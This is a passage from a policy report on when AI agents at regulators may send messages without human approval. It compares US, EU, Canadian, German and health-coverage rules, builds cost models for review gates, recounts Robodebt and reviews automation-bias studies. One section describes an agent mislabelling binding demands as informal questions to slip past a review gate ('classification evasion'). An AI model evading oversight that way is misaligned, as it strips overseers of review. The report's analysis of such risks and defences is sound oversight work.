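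The Energy Department also had the only waiver FedScoop described in any detail. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

The NRC was among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses. That is plausible if its staff use their chatbot and office assistants only to find documents and improve drafts, but it is hard to check. The inventory combines many uses into a few entries, while the test in M-25-21 depends on the specific output and the decision it is used for. Relying on the chatbot's summary in an acceptance review, a stage for which the NRC also lists a use of AI, could be high-impact even if asking the same chatbot to find a regulation is not.

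The Departments of Transportation, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory in time for its report. Two of the regulators that have adopted AI fastest, the patent office (Commerce) and the FDA (Health and Human Services), are part of these departments.

Homeland Security is an example of late compliance. In January, FedScoop reported that immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, although the agency had not finished its impact assessment. When the department posted its new inventory in July, it had filled in most of the risk sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

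The department had also downgraded a few systems. It explained that one, a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for downgrading another, an identity tool that travellers use themselves, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Outsiders most need the file when a system is downgraded, but Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, observed that "the file gets thinner" once the department decides a system is lower risk.

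The department moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, which can also exempt it from the practices, even though the inventory listed the tool as in operation since September 2025. The department did raise one tool to high-impact, an airport screening tool called Answer Engine. It described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Bowman thought that was inconsistent, since the tool could lead to someone being unable to travel.

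None of these uses involves a licence like those the NRC or the patent office issues, and enforcement agencies may be unusually secretive. Still, the memorandum depends on each agency to classify its own tools and publish its reasons, and in the first year agencies often left the reasons out. Anex-Ries noted that agencies had known of broadly similar requirements since March 2024.

### Does M-25-21 still stand?

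The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which introduced the term "super intelligence", as a change of terminology. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order leaves previously issued regulations and other documents unchanged unless someone amends them later.

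So M-25-21 almost certainly remains in force, because it was issued before the order and the order changes vocabulary, although neither Wiley nor the other legal summary, Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, mentions the memorandum by name. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, so a narrower definition there could reduce the number of tools the memorandum covers even if its text stays the same.

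### The EU AI Act: someone who is able to intervene

The EU's AI Act also attaches duties to the system, but it divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A regulator is a deployer if it buys an agent, and both provider and deployer if it builds its own.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. She also needs a stop button or similar way to bring the system to a safe halt. The provider must also make it possible for her to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

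Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. When a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses helps make decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people.

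These articles mostly require that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. An official who can stop any message within 24 hours could meet Article 14 even if she rarely stops one. The Act requires more in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the areas where public authorities are most likely to use such systems.

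The list of high-risk uses leaves out much of what regulators do. It covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits and services, and to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. It also covers several uses in policing and the courts, and systems that act as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water, but not licensing in general. An AI system that helps keep a power station's supply safe may therefore be high-risk, while an agent that reviews the station's licence application may not be. The guard's case probably also falls outside the list, because the employment heading is about recruiting and managing workers and doesn't mention public licences to work.

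Even a listed use is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. This exemption limits which systems are covered, much as "principal basis" does in the United States, and people will probably argue over it in the same way. The Act is stricter in one respect, since a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

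The duties don't apply yet. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a deadline of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) now gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. The original text also gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 if they were already in use before August 2026 and their design didn't change significantly.

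McClune complains that nobody explains how to comply or who the responsible person is. The first complaint goes too far, given the abilities that Article 14 lists, but the second is fair, because competence and authority can belong to different people. The engineer who would recognise a bad request may be too junior to stop it, and the manager who can stop it may not understand valves. Naming a qualified overseer also doesn't guarantee that the person does the overseeing. McClune cites a September report that several contractors hired to grade ChatGPT's answers had lost their work for using AI to do the grading.

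### Canada: the level of impact decides

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making specifies much more clearly when a person must decide. It applies to federal institutions that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, the institution completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

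The levels depend on how much the decisions affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long the effects last. At Level I the effects are slight and easy to reverse, and at Level IV they are very serious and irreversible. The system may decide by itself at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene.

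In the terms used for messages, a system needs a blocking gate on every final decision at Level III and no such gate at Level II. A questionnaire determines the level by producing an impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and Level III starts just above 50%. An institution that has taken at least 80% of the available measures to reduce risk gets a 15% deduction. Suppose a licensing tool scores 55%. The deduction lowers the score to about 47% if it means 15% of the score, or to 40% if it means 15 percentage points. Either way, the tool drops to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

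Rewarding an institution for good safeguards is reasonable, and it gives officials a reason to adopt them. But staff's ability to override the system is one of the safeguards that earns credit, so promising this ability can help an institution avoid the requirement that a person make the decision.

The Canadian approach has the advantage of settling the question in advance, so no official has to judge in each case whether the AI was a principal basis. But it is blunt, because the level applies to the whole system and an easy grant gets the same treatment as a doubtful refusal. If a reactor regulator put all its correspondence through one Level III system, a person would have to make every final decision, but the level would settle little about the formal requests and informal answers that come before those decisions.

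### Germany: no full automation where there is discretion

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a licence or a refusal. The section does not cover acknowledgments and informal questions because they do not decide anything.

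Discretion here means choosing what to do once the facts are established, such as whether to fine a firm or warn it. A margin of judgment means that the law leaves an assessment to the authority, as in some examinations, and courts only partly review the result. A fee that follows mechanically from a table involves neither, so a legislature could let a computer issue the fee notice. The same section would reserve the choice between a fine and a warning for an official.

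Both conditions have to hold. Even when a decision is purely mechanical, the authority can't automate it unless a law allows it to, which at least means that a legislature has had the chance to consider what happens when the machine is wrong.

The main example is tax, where a separate statute lets the authorities assess returns automatically when nothing calls for an official's attention, but requires them to select a sufficient number of returns at random for a full human check. If a taxpayer uses the free-text field on the return to report unusual features of the case, an official must also review it. Under general administrative procedure, an authority that uses automation must likewise consider significant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss.

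However, discretion is a poor guide to where errors occur. If the law required the authority to refuse anyone with a certain conviction, there would be no discretion, and a legislature could allow an automatic refusal. The software would still match the guard to the wrong man. The authority's duty to consider what the guard reports would protect him, but he can report the mix-up before the refusal only if someone tells him about the match. By contrast, deciding whether a reactor design is safe enough to license takes so much expert assessment that full automation would be hard to reconcile with the section, even if an agent's analysis were usually right.

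Section 35a also applies only to full automation. If an official approves an agent's draft, the authority can argue that she made the decision, and the question is again whether she was really involved.

### Health coverage: machines may approve, people must refuse

Some US health rules treat decisions differently depending on their outcome. Many insurers require a doctor to get approval before certain treatments, and they refuse requests for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. AI can read these requests quickly, which has made legislators and patients worry about automatic refusals.

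Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing AI for such reviews in January 2026. The test, the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model, covers six states and a short list of procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Technology companies review the requests using software that can support a quick approval, but only an appropriately licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't qualify for payment.

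California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, sets a similar rule for private health plans and insurers. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent clinician must determine medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Read literally, this requirement could cover approvals too, since finding that a treatment is necessary is also a determination. But the express ban on AI decisions applies only to outcomes that leave the patient worse off.

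The verbs "modify" and "delay" matter as much as "deny". "Modify" stops an insurer from automatically approving ten therapy sessions when the doctor asked for twenty. A licensing authority could similarly grant a licence with conditions that the applicant can't afford, and a rule that covered only outright refusals wouldn't prevent this. "Delay" is harder to comply with. If the tool sets aside every doubtful request for a clinician and there are too few clinicians, patients wait because of the software, even if it never issues a denial. To comply, an insurer needs enough clinicians to handle the doubtful requests.

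Letting software approve requests but reserving refusals for people saves a lot of work when most requests succeed. If a health plan receives 1,000 requests, the software approves 800, and a clinician spends ten minutes on each of the rest, the clinician works about 33 hours instead of the 167 needed to review them all. Patients whose requests are approved have no reason to complain that a machine made the decision, and the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

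That last point doesn't apply to most licensing. When a regulator wrongly approves a reactor, the neighbours bear the risk and nobody at the company has a reason to object. If the guard really had been violent, a mistaken approval would have endangered people who had no part in the case. A gate that covers only refusals suits a benefit whose wrongful award mainly costs money, but many regulators exist because wrongful approvals can do more serious harm.

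It also matters who employs the reviewer. Under WISeR, the technology companies supply the clinicians and earn a share of the spending they avert, so a clinician reviewing a request that the software has flagged works for a company that profits if she denies it. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and can audit the decisions, which may weaken that incentive. A regulator's own staff don't normally earn more by refusing, but a target for clearing cases could push them towards whichever decision is quicker.

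Kupor's hiring memo shows that the two approaches can be combined. It starts from the effect of a decision, and then asks for more checking where the AI's recommendation would remove an applicant. In full, the triggers compare as follows:

| Rule | What triggers the human role | What a person must do | What can proceed without a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Effect: AI output is a principal basis for a serious decision | Provide suitable oversight; review or hear an appeal afterwards, when appropriate | Potentially any decision, if the oversight is suitable |
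| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Purpose: the system is for a listed high-risk use | Monitor, with the ability to override and stop; two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Most decisions, while a competent person oversees the system |
| Canada's Directive | Impact level: III or IV | Make the final decision | Decisions at Levels I and II |
| Germany's section 35a | Discretion or a margin of judgment, or no law that permits automation | Take part in the decision, so that it isn't fully automated | Decisions without discretion that a law allows a machine to make |
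| Medicare's WISeR model | Refusal of payment | A licensed clinician decides | Approvals |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusal, delay or reduction of care on medical grounds | A licensed clinician decides | Approvals, on the usual reading |

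## How can an agency decide which messages should wait for a person?

Most laws on automated decisions focus on one feature of a decision, such as its effect or the discretion it involves, and cover little of a regulator's other correspondence. An agency that lets AI agents send messages needs a release rule for all of it. One workable method is to put a blocking gate on every class of message that binds someone or could do irreparable harm. For the remaining classes, the agency compares the burden of review with the loss it would prevent.

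### Seven criteria

Legal effect is usually the easiest criterion to apply. Formal information requests and refusals have legal effect, so they should wait for an official. Messages that only confirm receipt have no legal effect.

A message can also harm someone without having any legal effect. Suppose an agent writes to the security guard's employer to ask about a conviction that belongs to another man. The guard may lose his job even though he keeps his licence.

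Reversibility depends on how much of the damage the agency can repair and how soon. Staff can correct a wrong search code in a minute. They can also restore a guard's suspended licence, but they cannot give back the shifts the guard missed in the meantime.

One criterion is whether the message starts a deadline. A mistake in such a message does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, because the applicant loses time every day. Some messages that look purely administrative meet this criterion, such as a notice that the agency has issued a request.

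With confidential material, the recipient matters as much as the content. A question that quotes a fuel design reveals nothing to the firm that owns the design, but the same question sent to a competitor is a serious breach. Software that looks only for the label "proprietary" would treat the two messages alike, so it also needs to check whether the recipient owns the information.

Routine correspondence can involve discretion that is easy to miss. If the guard files a document two days late because he was in hospital, someone has to decide whether to accept that excuse. An agent that replies "your document arrived after the deadline" has in effect rejected it, even though the reply looks like a plain statement of fact.

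Novelty matters because an agent's record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will do on a new one. In Dave and colleagues' cost model for nuclear licensing, questions about first-of-a-kind methods always go to a human specialist, although in the main scenario they assume that AI takes over 55% of the labour on those questions.

Harm and reversibility are matters of degree, so an agency can weigh them against the time and effort review takes. The other five work better as triggers for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, has a similar list. It lets automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sends a person anything high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A regulator needs finer distinctions among the messages it sends, because under a literal reading of "external", every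 message to an applicant, even a receipt, would have to wait for a person.

### A decision function from software engineering

An agency also has to turn its criteria into rules that software can apply. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes such rules in a framework called GAIE. The framework covers code that AI agents write inside banks and other regulated firms rather than letters to the public, but the problem of sorting work by risk is much the same.

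The function needs four facts about a coding task. They are whether the task affects an activity that a regulator reserves for human oversight, which Kang calls "strategic", how directly it affects customers, whether the firm can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is. The software then works through these rules and stops at the first one that fits:

1. A strategic task goes to Tier 1.
2. A task that directly affects customers goes to Tier 2.
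3. A task that indirectly affects customers goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or is irreversible.
4. If the software isn't confident about the four facts, the task goes to Tier 1.
5. A task one step away from a strategic function in the code goes to Tier 1, and a task with a more distant link goes to Tier 2.
6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

In Tier 1, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code, and then approves the release. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, but a person must still approve the release. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", although it has a blocking gate. In Tier 3, the agent releases the code itself, under monitoring. For an imaginary bank, changing the threshold for approving loans is Tier 1, updating the transfer screen in the mobile app is Tier 2, and adding a field to an internal log is Tier 3.

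The order of the rules undermines Kang's argument that raising any risk never reduces oversight and that detected uncertainty never leads to too little oversight. An internal task one step away from loan approval reaches rule 5 and gets Tier 1. If the same task also affected customers directly, rule 2 would apply first and put it in Tier 2, so the riskier task would get less oversight. A customer-facing task whose regulatory status is uncertain also stops at rule 2, before the software checks its confidence. Moving rules 4 and 5 ahead of rule 2 would fix both problems.

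A regulator couldn't use the function unchanged, because every message to an applicant affects the applicant directly, and rule 2 would therefore make even receipts wait for a person. It would make more sense for the rule to consider a message's effect on the recipient instead of its closeness to the customer. It is also unclear how much time the scheme saves. Kang estimates that firms would keep about 91% of the speed of ungoverned AI coding, but the estimate assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and uses no data from a working deployment.

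The framework's rules for changing a tier are useful because they make it harder to relax oversight than to tighten it. A security incident or a change in regulation raises the tier at once. To lower it, a firm needs at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the approval of its compliance staff.

Twenty messages is a small sample, though. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one message out of ten still has a 12% chance of getting 20 right in a row. A low rejection rate may also just mean that the reviewer approves everything. Before relaxing a gate, an agency could slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, a test that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

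### When does a gate cost less than the errors it stops?

For messages that the triggers leave open, an agency can compare costs. Let p be the chance that a message contains a serious error, L the loss if that error goes out, and d the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let c be the cost of the review and w the cost of the delay. Then the expected costs are:

cost with no review = p × L

cost with a blocking gate = c + w + p × (1 − d) × L

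The last term is there because the reviewer misses some errors. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gate pays when:

p × d × L > c + w

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves almost the same rule for software that reads fields in financial documents. Under its rule, review is worthwhile when the chance that a field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after review. If r equals p × (1 − d), this reduces to p × d × L > c. The paper leaves out delay, but notes that a real model may need to include both delay and errors that reviewers introduce.

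Checking messages after they have gone out avoids the delay but prevents only part of the loss. Let u be the share of the loss that the agency can undo once it finds the error:

cost with after-the-fact review = c + p × L − p × d × u × L

If the review itself costs the same either way, a blocking gate is better than a later check only when:

p × d × (1 − u) × L > w

Waiting is worthwhile if the irreparable part of the loss that a reviewer would prevent is larger than the loss caused by the delay. When staff can undo everything, u is 1 and checking later always leads to a smaller total loss. For a message that reveals a trade secret, u is close to 0, so a later check does almost nothing for the firm that owned it.

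Two cases show how this works. In both, 5% of messages contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 120 hours and $250 an hour, which come from Dave and colleagues' model of a complex formal request.

- **Informal question.** A mistaken question wastes $1,000 of engineers' time. Review costs $40 and delay costs $20. A correction within two days saves half the loss, and one at the end of the month saves nothing.
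- **Complex formal request.** A needless request wastes 120 hours at $250, or $30,000. Review costs $500 and delay costs $300. Withdrawing the request within two days saves 90% of the loss, and withdrawing it at the end of the month saves 20%.

| Release rule | Expected cost per informal question | Expected cost per formal request |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $50 | $1,500 |
| Blocking gate | $75 | $1,250 |
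| Check within two days of sending | $72.50 | $1,055 |
| Check at the end of the month | $90 | $1,790 |

A gate on the informal question prevents $35 of expected loss at a cost of $60, so the agency should let that message go out without review. A gate on the formal request prevents $1,050 at a cost of $800. But if the reviewer catches only half the errors instead of 70%, that gate prevents just $750 and costs more than it saves. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how to qualify AI agents for use in companies, similarly found that the assumed success rate of human review affected achievable reliability more than the agents' own capability did.

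On these figures, a prompt check after sending is the cheapest way to handle the formal request, because the applicant has barely started work when the agency withdraws it. But the $195 saving over the gate depends on someone checking within two days, and a check at the end of the month costs more than no review at all. A formal request also starts a deadline and binds the applicant until the agency withdraws it, so it should stay behind the gate despite the saving. The calculation is more useful for deciding how much time to spend on the review.

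The agency also has to count other people's losses. Much of the $30,000 falls on the applicant, while the agency pays for its own reviewers. If it counts only its own costs, it will hold too few messages.

Extra reviews can also reduce the attention reviewers give to their other work. Suppose the reviewer who handles 15 complex formal requests a week must also approve every informal question, and the extra reading lowers her success rate on the formal requests from 70% to 60%. With the same error rate and loss as before, that adds $2,250 a week in expected losses, which the $40 cost of reviewing an informal question does not include.

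Errors can also spread from one message to the next, as when an agent bases a new question on a mistaken answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its example, the harm from one action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The exact share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread, but the result is a reason to check some informal questions even though checking any single one loses money. The agency can also use the sample to estimate p, which it would otherwise have to guess.

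The rule leaves out rights and fairness. If a wrongful refusal costs a guard $3,000 in wages and an executive $30,000, a check on the executive's case counts for ten times as much under the rule, although both have the same right to a properly considered decision. An average error rate can also hide who suffers the errors. Software that matches names will make most of its mistakes with people who have common names, so they can face a high error rate even when the overall p is low. For these reasons, the triggers come before the calculation.

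### Release rules for common messages

Applied to a regulator's correspondence, the method gives roughly these results. National law may require more.

| Message | Release rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare receipt | Send; check a sample later | Changes nothing and is easy to correct |
| Acceptance for review, or rejection as incomplete | Blocking gate | Opens or stops the review and can start the timetable |
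| Informal question with nothing confidential | Send, up to a cap; check a sample later | Review usually costs more than it saves |
| Any message that shows confidential material to a new reader | Blocking gate | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Reminder of an existing deadline | Send and notify an official | A wrong date can do harm, but a quick correction repairs it |
| Short extension that the applicant asked for | Veto window, within limits an official has set | Helps the applicant, who may need it quickly |
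| Advice on what the agency will accept | Blocking gate | The applicant may spend money in reliance on it |
| Formal information request, including its notice and any draft that starts the deadline | Blocking gate | Binds the applicant |
| Safety evaluation | Blocking gate | Depends on expert judgment and supports the final decision |
| Grant, refusal or penalty | Blocking gate | Settles rights; a wrongful grant can endanger outsiders |
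| Debt or penalty because someone didn't reply | Blocking gate, with evidence other than silence | The person may never have received the message |

Although most rows in the table have a blocking gate, most messages probably won't have to wait for a person. In the earlier example, only the 15 formal requests among the week's 200 messages had to wait. The table's rules would still hold more for review than the nuclear protocol would if an agency gated only the text of formal requests, an option Dave and colleagues mention.

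The extension is an exception to the trigger for legal effect because it changes the applicant's position only in the applicant's favour and within limits an official has already chosen. If the delay would hurt someone else, such as neighbours waiting for a safety repair, the extension should wait for approval.

### Messages that slip past a gate

Some messages are harmless individually but together amount to a formal demand. Based on the hours in Dave and colleagues' cost model, 60 routine questions impose as much work as one complex formal request, but an agent could send them without an official's approval. A running total of estimated work for each applicant and subject would work better than a daily cap, because an agent that sends five questions a day would still reach 60 in 12 days. After, say, 20 hours of estimated work, the next question would wait for an official, who could see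 the whole series and decide whether to continue.

Applicants may not feel free to ignore informal questions either. If an agency treats unsatisfactory informal answers as grounds for a formal request, as in the protocol's second demonstration, it should tell applicants so, and the official who approves the formal request should check that the earlier questions were reasonable.

Informal advice causes a different problem, because a firm may act on it even though it isn't binding. Suppose the firm asks whether its valve needs a separate test, and the regulator's agent replies that existing data should be enough. The firm cancels the test. A year later a reviewer asks for the results, and the firm has to rebuild its test rig. Joseph Pintarich lost out in much the same way when he relied on the Australian tax office's letter.

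A disclaimer that the advice isn't binding protects the agency but doesn't reduce the firm's loss. It would be better to let agents quote published guidance without approval, but hold any message that applies the guidance to a particular case. When it isn't clear which kind a message is, it should wait for a person.

An agent may also put its message in a class that has no gate. If it is instructed to close cases quickly, it could learn that informal questions get faster answers than formal requests and label its demands as informal questions. It could also mislabel a message by mistake. Kang calls this threat "classification evasion" and recommends checking links to sensitive functions and treating uncertain cases strictly, but concedes that these defences can fail when the information about a task is wrong and the software assigns it high confidence.

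One remedy is to take the choice away from the agent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule engine, separate from the agent's reasoning, that decides whether an action may go ahead and whether a person must approve it first. The authors work for a company that develops AI agents, and their paper presents a design and a way to evaluate it. Separation helps only if the engine has its own evidence about the message. If the engine relies on a label that the agent wrote, it will release a mislabelled demand just as the agent would have.

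The engine could instead look in the text for dates, demands for documents and words such as "must", and apply the stricter class whenever the text and the label disagree. Some errors would still get through, so staff should also sample the ungated messages. Suppose four of the week's 185 ungated messages are really formal demands. A random check of 10% has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of them that week. Over two months at the same error rate, the chance rises to about 97%. Sampling can therefore reveal a persistent fault, but probably too late to help the first applicants it affects.

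### Robodebt: when silence became a debt

The most dangerous message may be one that looks like a request but carries a penalty for not replying. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent such messages to hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of findings from the royal commission into the scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes.

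Australian income support depends on what a person actually earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared people's own declarations with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checked each one and contacted the person. If the mismatch remained, they asked the employer for details before deciding whether to raise a debt.

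In 2015 the government approved a plan to automate most of this work and examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years. The plan was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It worked like this:

1. Software compared the employer's annual figure with the income the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
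3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period, often a whole year.
4. If the average for a fortnight was above the limit for full benefits, the software treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
5. The department then recovered the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors.

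Averaging produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in a job that lasted half the year, and properly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The software would spread her pay over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight she was on benefits. It could then issue a debt for benefits she was fully entitled to. If she answered the letter by confirming that A$13,000 was the correct annual total, the software would still average it.

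Many people never answered. The department wrote to addresses that could be years out of date, and left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that the trial results had indicated that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60% of the planned cases. The department went ahead without a proper evaluation. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averages.

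The letters also left it unclear whether they were informal questions or formal demands. They told people "You need to tell us", but didn't invoke any of the legal powers that would have obliged them to answer. At least when the scheme began, the department's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Under the scheme, the department then asked for proof of earnings from as long as five years before, so people who had followed its advice had thrown away the evidence they now needed.

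In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. A tribunal later set aside some of the debts, but the department corrected those cases individually and continued the scheme. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

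The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, found that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission cleared the four other people it investigated.

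A blocking gate on the debt notices would have been expensive, but it would probably have paid for itself. If three-quarters of 20,000 cases a week had ended in an averaged debt, and each debt had taken half an hour to review, the department would have needed about 200 full-time officers. The average refund was about A$1,960, so if half the debts were wrong and officers caught 70% of the errors, each review would have prevented almost A$690 in wrongful debt, not counting any distress.

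That calculation assumes that the officers could reject an average. A whistleblower inside the department said staff weren't allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. Under that instruction, d would have been close to zero, and 200 officers would have approved the false debts. The old procedure worked better because staff had to find evidence of a debt before they raised it. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes the change as shifting the onus onto the client to prove their innocence.

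The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people get ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery. It also called for a clear route to review of automated decisions, and for agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Services Australia says the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle.

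An agency can let an AI agent send the first letter without approval if ignoring it has no consequences. Before a failure to reply leads to a debt, a penalty or a refusal, an official should confirm that the person received the letter and that the file contains independent evidence for the decision. An agent shouldn't deny the reactor firm's application just because the firm didn't reply within 30 days, since the request may have gone to an engineer who had left.

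## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Reviewers catch some errors, but fewer than most oversight rules assume, and they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is one of the most direct tests of this on experts. It had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 45%. If an agency's reviewers did only as well as the very experienced radiologists, more than half of its AI agent's faulty messages would still go out.

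Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice, as the official did when she refused the security guard a licence over another man's conviction. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, and researchers disagree about which failure is more common.

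### Early studies of public decisions

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three types of policy depends on. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look safe and shifting the blame for errors onto junior staff.

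The officials in his examples sometimes trusted algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Many were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

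Green's review describes an earlier generation of tools, mostly risk scores and face matching. Later experiments with officials found less blind trust. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The 605 citizens in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

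The second experiment, with 904 citizens, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept an unfavorable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a machine or a person had made it. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were more cautious because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents who received childcare benefits.

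These results show that people trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert, but people may trust both too much. It is also unclear how long the civil servants' caution lasted after news coverage of the scandal ended.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these would probably miss a mistake that confirms a hunch, though they might well correct one that surprises them. If the official in the guard's case already thought he looked unreliable, the wrong conviction would have seemed to confirm her view.

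### Did professionals correct a discriminatory AI?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether players repaid trust. They then used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower.

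The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers warned those who had the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

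Despite the warning, they were no more sceptical of the generic model than others were of the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that professionals without AI slightly favoured women. Those using the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

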